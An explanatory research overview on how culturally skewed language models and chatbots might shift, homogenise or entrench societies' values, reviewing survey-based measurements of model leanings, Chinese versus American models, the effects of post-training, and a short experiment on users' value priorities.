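# How culturally skewed AI systems could change societies over the long term

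## What is the concern, and what would have to be true for it to happen?

An AI system is culturally skewed if it tends to express values closer to those of some societies than to those of others whose members use it. The concern is mostly about language models, which learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text, and the chatbots built on them, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People ask chatbots how to word a message to a parent, whether to leave a job, or how to settle a quarrel with a neighbour. Many of the answers reflect a view of what matters, and a view that sounds like common sense in one country can sound odd or rude in another.

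A single culturally skewed answer changes very little. But about a billion people now get answers from a fairly small number of AI systems, and the concern is that over years and generations this could make societies more alike, harden existing inequalities between them, or make present values difficult to change. ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so no one has yet observed a generation that grew up with it. The case for concern is therefore an argument with several steps, some supported by much better evidence than others.

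### How a language model comes to express values

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. First, the model processes a huge body of text and learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Then, in post-training, it learns how to answer users. Developers give it examples of good answers, then have people rate its own answers and train it towards the kind the raters prefer. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* that the statistical patterns of the original text remain the main influence on a model's behaviour even after post-training.

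Values can enter at either stage. The original text comes largely from the web, and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) traces how web text comes to over-represent views that are already dominant. Internet access is uneven, so young people and people in richer countries write more of what is there. Harassment drives some groups off the large sites. Developers then choose which pages to use. For GPT-2, an early model, OpenAI gathered pages that Reddit users had linked to, at a time when 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were under 30. For its successor, GPT-3, OpenAI filtered the web for pages resembling that collection and added Wikipedia and books. Both models are obsolete, but any system that learns to predict text reproduces common patterns more readily than rare ones.

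Ratings can also introduce a cultural skew. Companies hire raters in many countries but train them to apply standardised Western criteria, according to *AI is changing more than your writing*, USC Dornsife's account of a research review led by the social psychologist Yalda Daryani. A Kenyan rater and a Canadian rater may then reward the same answer even if their own preferences differ.

All this gives the system a cultural orientation, meaning the pattern of values and norms in its answers as compared with those of human societies. Researchers most often find that models resemble WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) populations.

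### How researchers measure values

To say that a system leans towards one society, or that people have moved, researchers need a scale. Two are in wide use.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, distinguishes ten basic values and arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values share a motive and opposite values conflict. The circle reduces to two oppositions. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) opposes conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (power and achievement) opposes self-transcendence (benevolence towards one's own circle, and universalism, or concern for everyone and for nature). Hedonism falls between openness and self-enhancement. Samples from 67 nations fit this structure, and *Relations between higher order basic values*, a later analysis of data from 104 countries, found both oppositions within countries,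 as the theory predicts. People in different places rank the ten values very differently but seem to face much the same trade-offs. If the circle also describes how people's values change, which is a further assumption, a system that nudged its users towards novelty and independence would also tend to nudge them away from custom and obedience.

Schwartz distinguishes values, which are abstract goals that a person ranks against each other, from attitudes, which concern particular things. The two are connected. Among more than 35,000 respondents to a European survey in 2002–3, those who put more weight on tradition and conformity agreed less that gay people should be free to live as they wish. But a chatbot that changes someone's opinion on a single policy has not necessarily changed their values, and many experiments measure only the opinion.

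Researchers usually compare the values of whole societies using the cultural map developed by political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. The map draws on the World Values Survey (WVS), which has run in many countries since 1981, and places each society on two axes. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and a say in decisions. Researchers can put the same questions to a language model and plot its answers on the map as if it were another country.

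They usually report the size of a change or a difference as an effect size, *d*:

*d* = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread. If scores on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, and the average moves by half a point, then *d* is 0.25. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

### The argument, link by link

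For a skew in AI systems to change societies over the long term, five things have to hold.

1. The systems have a skew.
2. The skew reaches people in many societies.
3. It moves them. Contact with the system shifts what users value, at least a little.
4. The movement lasts or accumulates. A shift that fades by the following week leaves nothing behind, unless the next conversation renews it.
5. Nothing offsets it. Families, schools, religions, rival media and deliberate resistance all act on values as well, and could cancel the effect.

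Each of these five steps can look likely even if the whole sequence is doubtful. If each step has an 80% chance of happening, given the ones before it, the chance of all five happening is only about 33%. Each step can also happen to a greater or lesser degree, so it is more useful to ask how much influence remains after the last step than whether all five happen.

Reach is the easiest condition to measure. Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of the world's working-age people, or roughly a billion, used a generative AI product in the second quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The share is growing fast. It rose from 16.3% to 17.8% in the first quarter alone, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). Use is higher in the Global North (28.8%) than in the Global South (16.2%), and the gap is widening.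 So for now, the people whose values probably differ most from those of a WEIRD-leaning system use it least.

Microsoft scales these estimates up from anonymised usage data on its own platforms, and they are least certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). The uncertainty about China matters because many people there use Chinese systems, which may be culturally skewed in a different way. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT alone, but its published method counts accounts and browser cookies, so one person can be counted more than once, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*.

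Before language models, schoolbooks, films and search engines had already spread some societies' values widely to others. Sourati and his co-authors think language models differ because people still had to absorb and adapt the material from those older technologies for themselves, whereas a model gives them finished reasoning and wording, and the same few models do this for hundreds of millions of people. This is a plausible reason to expect a stronger effect, but they don't measure the difference.

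The usual argument that cultural skew would accumulate is based on a feedback loop. Models learn from what people write, people adopt some of the models' phrasing and ideas, and later models learn from what those people then write. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) makes a related point about scale, that each narrowing looks small on its own and the concern is their combined effect.

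Older research on values suggests that AI's influence could be lasting but limited. Schwartz reports Inglehart's finding that people form their values in adolescence and change them little afterwards. Chatbots may therefore barely change the values of someone who first uses one at forty, but even a small change in a teenager's values may last for life, and the full effect would take decades to appear in a national average. Schwartz also describes how people adapt their values to their circumstances. People with freedom in their jobs come to value self-direction more, and those who live through hardship and upheaval come to value security and power more. A chatbot's advice would have to compete with these influences.

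### Drift, convergence and entrenchment

Writers on this subject often fail to distinguish three effects that can occur separately. Drift means that people's average values move towards those an AI system expresses. Convergence, which much of the literature calls homogenisation, means that societies or people become more alike. Entrenchment means that an existing set of values or advantages becomes harder to change.

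Suppose society A scores 2 on some value, society B scores 8, and an AI system they both use scores 7. If each society moves a tenth of the way towards the system's score, A goes from 2 to 2.5 and B from 8 to 7.9. The gap between them falls from 6 to 5.4, which is convergence, and their joint average rises from 5 to 5.2, which is drift. Under different assumptions, one can happen without the other.

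| Case | Society A | Society B | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| System at 7, both societies move | 2.5 | 7.9 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| System at 5, both societies move | 2.3 | 7.7 | 5.4 | 5 |
| System at 9, only society B moves | 2 | 8.1 | 6.1 | 5.05 |

With the system at 5, midway between the two societies, the gap closes as much as before, but the joint average does not change. If everyone moves a tenth of the way to the same point, every difference between them shrinks by a tenth, wherever that point lies. A system that gives everyone the same answers can therefore cause convergence without any skew, so making models culturally neutral would not prevent it. In the last row, only society B uses the system, and the two societies move further apart.

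A tenth is a generous assumption, and so is assuming that everyone in a society moves. If only users move, and people use AI at the Global South's rate in society A and at the Global North's rate in society B, the system at 7 moves A to about 2.08 and B to about 7.97. The gap then falls only to 5.89. Steps of that size could build up over time only if they repeat.

Entrenchment is harder to see. Suppose that without AI, a reform movement would have brought society B's score down from 8 to 4 within a generation. The AI system's answers still score 7, because it learned from older text, and they draw people a tenth of the way back toward that score, to 4.3. A survey would show that the society had changed a great deal and moved away from the AI's position. It could not show the 0.3 difference, because nobody can survey the same society without the system. The extreme case is lock-in, entrenchment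 so strong that it would last indefinitely.

Bender and colleagues raised an early version of this worry in 2021, which they called "value-lock" and applied to change within a society. Social movements win partly by changing the language people use to describe events, and a model trained on text from before the change keeps producing the older, less inclusive descriptions. They gave the example of Black Lives Matter. As the movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered new shootings of Black people faster and also created and revised articles on past ones, so how a model describes the same events would depend on when its developers collected the text. Movements that the press ignores might never appear in the training data.

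Part of the 2021 argument is out of date. It relied on the assumption that retraining large models often enough to keep up would cost too much even for large corporations, but leading developers now replace their models every few months. Training on newer text only partly resolves the concern, because a new model still learns mostly from older writing, and a growing share of recent writing is generated by earlier models.

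### Why poor understanding is a problem of its own

Nobody can yet say precisely where a given system falls on the scale. If researchers in the example knew only that it falls between 4 and 9, the joint average of the two societies could fall by as much as 0.1 or rise by as much as 0.4, so even the direction of drift would be unknown. The size and duration of the pull are also uncertain. A government that wanted to prepare for the effects, or to encourage them, would have little information to work with.

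Better auditing would help, up to a point. Bender and colleagues observed that auditors have to know in advance which social categories matter, and that most audits of the time started from American categories such as race and gender. Such an audit can miss problems with how a system treats caste, clan or religious standing, even when its users would notice them immediately.

The effects would also be unintended. To remove pornography and abuse, the people who built one widely used body of training text left out any page that contained a word from a list of about 400, most of them sexual. This also removed pages by and for gay people, because the list included words they use about themselves. In trying to improve data quality, the people who adopted the filter unintentionally made a decision about culture.

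Most cultural change is unplanned. No one planned what printing or television would do to family life, and an unplanned change can still be good. AI is unusual because a few companies could, in principle, change the cultural orientation of systems that a billion people use, if they knew what it was and had a legitimate way to decide what it should be. When an education ministry rewrites a school curriculum, parents can read it, object to it and vote. But a chatbot's orientation comes from filters, rating instructions and the statistics of old text, and its developers may not know what it tends to advise when someone asks in Bengali whether to move out of the family home.

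## Which cultures' values do AI systems express, and how firmly is this known?

Most of the language models that researchers have tested answer questions about values more like people in rich Western countries than like people elsewhere. This finding is consistent across studies of many models using several methods, but the details vary much more. Exactly how Western a model's answers are depends heavily on how researchers ask the questions, and the lean is clear for some values and absent or even reversed for others.

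### Ten survey questions and a map

The best-known evidence comes from *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023). The final version, from 2024, covers five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. The researchers told each model to answer as an average human being and gave it the ten questions behind the cultural map. These include how happy the respondent is, how important God is to them, whether most people can be trusted, and whether abortion is ever justifiable.

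Researchers place a country or a model on the map by combining the ten answers into two weighted sums, one for each axis. The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the combinations of answers on which countries differ most. The gap between a model and a country is the straight-line distance between them on the map.

Tao and colleagues compared the five models with 107 countries and territories. All were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries and farthest from countries in the map's African-Islamic region. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. GPT-3.5-turbo was 0.24 from Sweden and 5.14 from Jordan.

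Those models are now old and all came from one company. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the exercise with 88 countries and 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi–Chinese developers. Ten of the models answered enough questions to appear on the map, and all ten fell on its self-expression side.

| Model | Developer's country | Survival (−) to self-expression (+) | Traditional (−) to secular-rational (+) |
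|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | US | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| GPT-4o | US | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| Mistral-7B | France | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 |
| Phi3-Mini | US | 3.00 | −1.16 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | China | 2.72 | 3.77 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | US | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Gemma2-2B | US | 0.88 | 2.11 |

The models agree on only one axis. On the other, six are on the secular side and four on the traditional side. Even the three Qwen models, different sizes of the same system from the Chinese company Alibaba, are up to 4.6 units apart, which is more than the distance between GPT-4o and Jordan in the earlier study. Tao and colleagues' five models were also spread out along this axis. Both studies therefore support the claim that models put more weight than the average country on things like tolerance and having a say in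 decisions, but not the claim that models are consistently less religious or less traditional.

### How much of a position is noise?

Nguyen and Ahmad mainly wanted to know how far anyone can trust such positions. A model's answer to a question can change for two reasons that have nothing to do with culture. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer when the software starts from a different random seed (the number that fixes those random choices). Small changes in wording can also change the answer. For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad measured the variation across ten seeds and across 30 wordings of the instructions. They then compared it with how much the models differed from each other:

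noise-to-signal ratio = (variation across seeds + variation across wordings) ÷ spread between models

All three quantities are standard deviations. Suppose a model's answers to a question vary by 0.2 across seeds and by 0.5 across wordings, and different models' average answers vary by 0.6. The ratio is (0.2 + 0.5) / 0.6 = 1.17. The noise exceeds the signal, so asking the question once cannot reliably distinguish this model from a typical one.

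The ratio was above 1 for 49 (42%) of the 117 model–question pairs that Nguyen and Ahmad could score, and above 2 for 14 of them. Changing only the tone of the instructions, between neutral, friendly and combative, moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.4 map units but Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. For comparison, GPT-4o's average distance from all 107 countries in Tao and colleagues' study was 2.4 units. The answers of larger and newer models also varied. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different score from its original one in 25 of 29 rewordings, though its scores typically varied by only a little over one point on a ten-point scale.

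Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the cultural map. Llama3.1-8B refused to answer questions about homosexuality or abortion in any of the 30 wordings. AceGPT-7B, which its developers had trained further on Arabic text, refused to answer about national pride. Attitudes to sex, abortion and nation are among those that best separate cultures on the map, but developers often train models to avoid these topics. As safety training improves, more models may refuse to answer these surveys while still giving advice with a recognisable slant.

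The 42% figure weakens the general finding less than it might seem to. Adding the two kinds of noise together is a harsh choice. If they are independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. In the example above, that gives 0.54 and a ratio of 0.90, which passes. The ratio also divides by the spread between models, not between countries. If every model gave the same strongly Western answer, that spread would be close to zero, and even slight noise would produce a very large ratio despite the clear lean. A high ratio therefore undermines claims that one model is more Western than another, but it is little help in judging whether the models share a lean. On average, the friendly and combative tones pushed models further towards self-expression and secular values, so the neutral instructions did not create the lean.

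The choice of models is a more serious limit. Nine of the 12 have eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers) or fewer, far smaller than the commercial chatbots most people use. Two of the three commercial models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, date from 2024. The median ratio was lower for the commercial models (0.46) than for the small ones (1.05), but GPT-4o was one of the noisiest models in the study. Nguyen and Ahmad also ran the whole survey in English.

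A model can answer consistently and still misrepresent cultural differences. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) had JEV, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, answer survey questions as various Saudi and American people. Its 288,000 answers were almost perfectly repeatable, scoring 0.997 where 1 is perfect. But the difference they showed between the two countries was off by about 60% of the size of the real difference, mostly because JEV reversed the two countries on long-term orientation (roughly, how much people value thrift and persistence for the sake of the future).

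### What survey tests take for granted

Researchers have to make assumptions to get from a few survey answers to a claim about a model's culture. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) identified three such assumptions and tested them on five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

One of the properties Khan and colleagues tested is stability, which means that a model's leanings stay the same when a question changes in form but not in meaning. They took 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered, and reversed the order of the options or asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries' answers was 0.114, and these trivial changes often moved a model's answers by more than that.

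The options a test offers can even create a preference. An earlier study made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that the model valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries and also found unequal values, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. The model may still have a preference, just as a person who ticks "no preference" may lean one way under pressure. But few users force such a choice on a chatbot, so the neutral answer is probably closer to what they would see.

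Extrapolability is the assumption that a model which matches a culture on some issues will match it on others. To test it, Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by six cultural dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power, and then tried to recover the same groups from fewer dimensions. With only one or two, they did little better than chance. This was true of both the models' answers and the human data, so the problem is partly in culture itself. A model that agrees with Danes about abortion may disagree with them about authority. In politics, for example, *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the position that counts as neutral on an issue shifted with the language of the question in 11 models. For the pair of languages that differed most, one of them Chinese, all 11 models shifted in the same direction on public transport, but on other issues the gap shrank or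 reversed.

The last assumption, steerability, is that a model told to answer as a member of a given culture will do so accurately. The five models did so inconsistently.

Human survey results also vary between samples. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) repeatedly drew new samples from the World Values Survey and found that a country's results correlated with each other at between 0.66 and 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. The OpenAI and Google models they tested were less consistent than this in English, and even less consistent in Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. A single run with one wording is therefore weak evidence about any particular model. Averaging over many wordings reduces this problem, and Tao and colleagues averaged over ten for most of their models.

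### Is "Western" the right description?

Some researchers test what a model picks when given no information about the user, rather than using surveys. *DiSCo* (2026) had six models choose between options from 12 cultures. They picked British options 18% of the time and American ones 17%, where an even split would give each culture about 8%. The choices of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, were the most concentrated.

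Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados ran a much larger test of this kind in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (2026). They wrote 1,320 open questions, such as what values shape family life, translated them into 24 languages, and told eight models to answer briefly and choose the place themselves. In 43% to 78% of cases, depending on the model, the models chose a country where the question's language is official. When they chose a different country, five of the eight chose Japan most often, two chose the United States, and Gemini chose the two equally often. Across all eight models, Japan came up about 13,300 times and the United States about 9,500.

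This shows which countries models treat as good examples of a culture, but not whether the models share those countries' values. A travel magazine might feature Japan more than most countries without endorsing Japanese views on marriage. The result does show that a country's prominence in a model's answers does not depend only on being Western. The pattern also varies by subject. The United States overtook Japan on geography and the economy, and Japan fell to third or fourth on politics and history.

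Evidence on whether models default to American culture is mixed. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026), researchers added a line such as "I am from …" to a conversation and counted how often the model's answer changed. If a model's defaults were American, adding that the user was American should change very little. Yet the United States was never the country that changed a model's answers least, and for two models it changed them most, though the margins of error were wide. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) reports that models' default metaphors for time, death and freedom resembled their American ones more than those of some other cultures, but that no single culture was closest for every concept.

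The lean also depends on which society researchers compare the models with. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) gave three leading models (GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini) personal dilemmas from people in ten countries and scored the 840 answers against each country's results in the World Values Survey. A positive score meant that the advice was more individualist than the country's people. The average was +0.76. Nigeria had the largest gap, at +1.85, and India's was +0.82. Japan's score was −0.43, because the models' advice fit an old-fashioned image of Japan better than the views Japanese people now report. The individualist lean was strongest in dilemmas about marriage and gender roles, and it reversed in dilemmas about authority at work.

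The label "American" is also too broad. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Santurkar and colleagues that models trained on human feedback most resemble wealthier, educated and politically liberal Americans. An evangelical family in rural Alabama might find a chatbot's advice on marriage about as foreign as a family in Lagos would. "Western" is still useful shorthand for a cluster of attitudes, especially tolerance on sexual matters and a preference for individual choice in family life, but it is a poor guide to how a model will answer questions about work, religion or politics.

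### Do Chinese models express Chinese values?

The largest direct comparison suggests that Chinese models mostly offer users the same values as American ones, and so that a model's cultural orientation does not come simply from its developer's country. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models. One asks people to rate 36 statements about morality, and the other has 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce are justifiable. They compared the pattern of each model's answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people.

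All 20 models resembled American respondents more than Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey questions, this tilt was only about a tenth weaker in the Chinese models than in the American models. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, reduced the tilt only slightly. A few questions accounted for much of the tilt. Like the American respondents, the models considered homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment less justifiable.

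The evidence from the moral questionnaire is weaker than it looks, because the Chinese participants' average answers were themselves slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. The questionnaire will therefore make many sets of answers look American. Haslett and colleagues checked for this and found that every model leaned toward the American answers much more than the Chinese average did. The World Values Survey questions do not have this problem.

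Other researchers reached the opposite conclusion. *AI models as cultural beings* (Tan, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT with ErnieBot, from the Chinese company Baidu, and found that each largely reflected the norms and habits of thought of its own country. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026), a short workshop paper, found that Western models prioritized autonomy while Chinese models prioritized harmony.

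These results are partly compatible. On a hypothetical ten-point scale of sexual tolerance, the Chinese public might score 3, the American public 8, a Chinese model 6.5 and an American model 7.5. A researcher who compares the two models with each other will find that the Chinese one is closer to Chinese views, but one who compares them with the two publics will find that both are closer to American views. The age of the models may also explain some of the disagreement. Tan and colleagues tested versions 3.5 and 4 of each chatbot, while Haslett and colleagues included newer systems such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.

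Models from the same country also differ. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compares two Chinese models answering in Chinese. Qwen's answers closely matched the usual profile of Chinese values. DeepSeek's answers showed about as little acceptance of unequal power as the American models' answers did, and more indulgence than any of them. American models differ too. In a 2025 study, Anthropic put more than 300,000 invented dilemmas to several models. On a question about pricing, Claude Opus 4's answer argued strongly for fair access, while the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stressed profit.

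The long-term argument depends heavily on which side is right. If Chinese and American systems share most of their skew, people who switch from one to the other will still be influenced in roughly the same direction, and competition between the two countries' companies will do little to offset it. If the systems really differ, their users' values could move in two different directions, and the gap between the two groups might grow. Haslett and colleagues' result deserves more weight for now because they made the larger comparison and measured the models against actual people, but it covers only two countries and a small set of moral questions.

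### What training text and post-training contribute

Haslett and colleagues cite an estimate that English makes up about half of the text on the web. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found that models tended to mention more countries when answering in languages with a larger share of web text (a correlation of 0.84). Only 31% of the mentions in English answers were of countries where English is an official language, while 83% of those in Assamese, a language of north-eastern India, were of India.

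Text in a language does not necessarily reflect the values of the people who speak it. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions* cites work by Naous and colleagues, who found that even models built for Arabic preferred Western names, foods and similar items to Arab ones in Arabic-language tasks. All three Qwen models were on the self-expression side of Nguyen and Ahmad's map, even though Qwen's developers trained it on a great deal of Chinese text.

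Some developers also train their models on the output of other companies' models, which can pass on values along with skills. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek did this with GPT models. Haslett and colleagues mention this practice as one possible reason Chinese models resemble American ones, but it would not explain where the American models' values came from.

Post-training is another possible explanation. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. In the moral questionnaire that Haslett and colleagues used, American respondents rated the items about care, which concern avoiding harm to others, higher than any others. Chinese respondents gave them only average ratings. A developer in any country who rewards harmlessness may therefore push a model towards the American pattern without meaning to. Tao and colleagues speculate that post-training also shifted the values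 expressed by OpenAI's models. GPT-3.5-turbo was the first of the five models they tested to learn from human ratings, and its answers were much more secular than GPT-3's. They can only speculate because OpenAI has published little about how it trained the later models.

The most direct test compares the same model before and after post-training. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues did this with 12 pairs of openly available models, using only English questions. They measured how evenly each model spread its mentions across countries, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. The score fell after post-training in 11 of the 12 pairs. For OLMo-2-7B, it fell from 0.84 to 0.64. They also tested the OLMo models partway through post-training and found that most of the change had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns from example answers. Later training on preferences changed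 much less. Many of the models mentioned more countries after post-training, but their mentions were more concentrated on Japan and the United States.

This is in tension with Sourati and his co-authors' view that the patterns of the original text remain the main influence on a model. Both may be true if the text determines what a model can produce and post-training determines which parts of it come up by default. But the before-and-after test counted countries and did not measure values. The format also changed between the two stages. Models without post-training cannot follow instructions reliably, so the researchers gave them sentences to complete instead of questions to answer, and Khan and colleagues' results show how much format can matter.

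Rystrøm and colleagues tried to separate the two causes through language. Danish is spoken mainly in Denmark, so if a model's values come from its original training text, its answers in Danish should express Danish values. If they come from post-training, which is mostly in English, those answers should look more American. The researchers also expected that models with a better command of a language might match local values more closely. This was true of Google's Gemma models but not of OpenAI's models outside English, so a better command of a language doesn't reliably lead to a closer match with local values.

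The cause of the skew matters because developers can change the example answers they use in post-training far more easily than what people have written on the web. If most of the skew enters in post-training, a company could probably reduce it within one model generation, though it would still have to decide what the example answers should look like.

### From survey answers to real conversations

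People rarely ask chatbots to answer survey questions, such as rating divorce from 1 to 10. Tao and colleagues themselves warned that a model's survey answers may not predict what it does in everyday use. People's survey answers correlate with their behaviour, but nobody has shown that the same is true of language models.

Testing models on real problems comes closer to everyday use. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi et al., 2026) uses 5,728 dilemmas posted on Reddit's advice forums, such as whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. The researchers used GPT-4o to identify the main value behind each option and grouped the values under four headings. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then had to choose an option, and the researchers calculated how often each model chose one heading over another when the two conflicted. All three models consistently put exploration and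 growth ahead of benevolence and connection.

This fits the individualist lean in the ten-country study, and it comes from choices about actual situations. Reversing the order of the two options left 92.5% of choices unchanged, so the models were much steadier here than in many surveys. But the calculation only ranks values against each other and does not measure how far the models' values are from those of any society. The dilemmas also come from users of English-language forums, who may face different choices from a farmer in Bihar.

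*Values in the Wild*, by Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), examines the values that Claude expresses to its users. The researchers took a week of conversations from February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended on judgement more than fact. A Claude model then listed the values expressed in each reply, where a value was any consideration about what is good or important that seemed to shape the reply. They found 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). These values concern how to assist someone well, rather than the questions that separate countries on the cultural map, such as those about God, national pride and abortion.

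Huang and colleagues argue that value frameworks built for humans may be a poor fit for AI systems. That seems right for most chatbot use, but a person's long-term values are more likely to change through the smaller number of conversations about family, faith and how to live. The values Claude expressed in those conversations depended strongly on the topic. For example, "healthy boundaries" came up far more than usual in relationship advice. The phrase sounds individualist, but the study did not compare Claude's values with those of any society, so it cannot show whether the advice was culturally skewed.

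Claude's replies also depended on what users said they valued. Claude expressed the same value as the user in 20.1% of cases when it supported a value the user had expressed, but in only 1.2% when it strongly resisted the user's values. Strong resistance occurred in 3.0% of conversations, mostly in response to requests for harmful or explicit content. A survey gives the model no user to adapt to, so it may exaggerate the skew that users with clear views encounter. But users stated no explicit value in 54.9% of conversations, and the model's defaults probably matter more there. A Claude model labelled the values in short English phrases, which could hide distinctions that matter in other languages.

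Anthropic's follow-up, *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026), shows that Claude's values vary with language. It analysed 309,815 conversations in 20 languages with three newer Claude models, and reduced the long list of values to four scales, one of which runs from warmth to rigour. After researchers adjusted for the topic, the task and the values users expressed, Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. It was also most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English.

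None of these scales matches an axis of the cultural map, so the results neither confirm nor contradict the survey findings. They do show that a model's position measured in English can't be assumed to hold in other languages. The ten-country study also found that language matters, though its effect depends on the model. Using a country's own language made Claude's advice less individualist and Gemini's more individualist, and made no difference to GPT-5.4's.

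The four scales capture only about 15% of the variation between conversations that remained after those adjustments, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. A Claude model again did the labelling. Anthropic checked it on 800 conversations translated into eight languages but could not rule out that the model judges some languages differently. If the differences are real, two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could reach different conclusions about how good it is. Anthropic does not yet know what in its training data causes this, or how much of it users would want.

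## Does using AI change what people value?

A single session with an AI system can change people's opinions, and one experiment suggests that it can also briefly change which values they prioritize. Nobody has yet shown that it changes anyone's values permanently. Most of the experiments last less than an hour and use American or British adults, so they are weak evidence of how ten years of daily chatbot use would affect a teenager in Lagos.

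Momentary priorities can change too, as well as attitudes and lasting values. They fall between the two, and are the values that someone has in mind while making a particular decision. For example, a woman who ranks family above career may still think mostly about money while she compares two job offers.

### A chatbot told to stay neutral

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports the experiment closest to ordinary use, in which nobody told the AI to persuade participants. In it, 200 American adults read three real dilemmas from Reddit and wrote advice for each. In each dilemma, someone's own interests conflicted with their obligations to other people. One person had to decide whether to take a better-paid job in another city when their partner preferred to stay. Another, a 23-year-old who paid half the household's rent and did most of the caring for a disabled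 sibling, wanted to move out. After writing each piece of advice, participants answered 19 questions about their own values.

Participants used AI only for the second dilemma, which 150 of them discussed with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told all three models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend an action or argue for any value. The other 50, the control group, read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

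The main measure was a personal-minus-social score. Participants rated how much they resembled various described people, from 1 to 6, and the researchers combined the ratings as follows:

personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) ÷ 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) ÷ 10

Each name stands for a person's average rating on that group of values, and each multiplier is the number of questions in that group. Suppose someone averages 4.2 on openness, 3.2 on self-enhancement, 3.8 on conservation and 4.6 on self-transcendence. Their personal average is 3.77 and their social average is 4.2, so their score is −0.43. A score of zero would mean they gave personal and social values equal weight.

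All four groups started with averages between −0.29 and −0.47. After the conversations, the averages of the three chatbot groups were positive, on the personal side of the scale. Compared with the control group, the shift was 0.43 points for ChatGPT (*d* = 0.51), 0.38 for Claude (*d* = 0.46) and 0.31 for Gemini (*d* = 0.37). Most of the shift came from higher ratings for self-enhancement, which covers power and achievement. Ratings of concern for others fell only slightly.

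On the next task, which had a new dilemma and no AI, the chatbot groups differed from the control group by −0.06 to +0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The chatbot groups' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27, but roughly a third of the narrowing came from the control group, whose scores rose by another 0.11. Fifty people per group are also too few to rule out a small remaining difference, which is what matters most over decades.

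Everyone, including the control group, read AI text, so the experiment measured what conversation adds to reading, not the effect of AI compared with no AI. Conversation also took about four minutes longer and could raise points the fixed text left out. Nobody discussed the dilemma with another person, and ten minutes with a friend might also have led people to think about their careers.

Rahman and colleagues think the most likely explanation is the WEIRD lean that the three models share. The shift towards personal focus fits the individualist advice and the preference for growth over connection that other researchers have found in these systems. But the experiment did not test a chatbot with a different lean. If one that favoured family duty also moved people towards personal focus, the cause would have to be something about the conversations other than their values.

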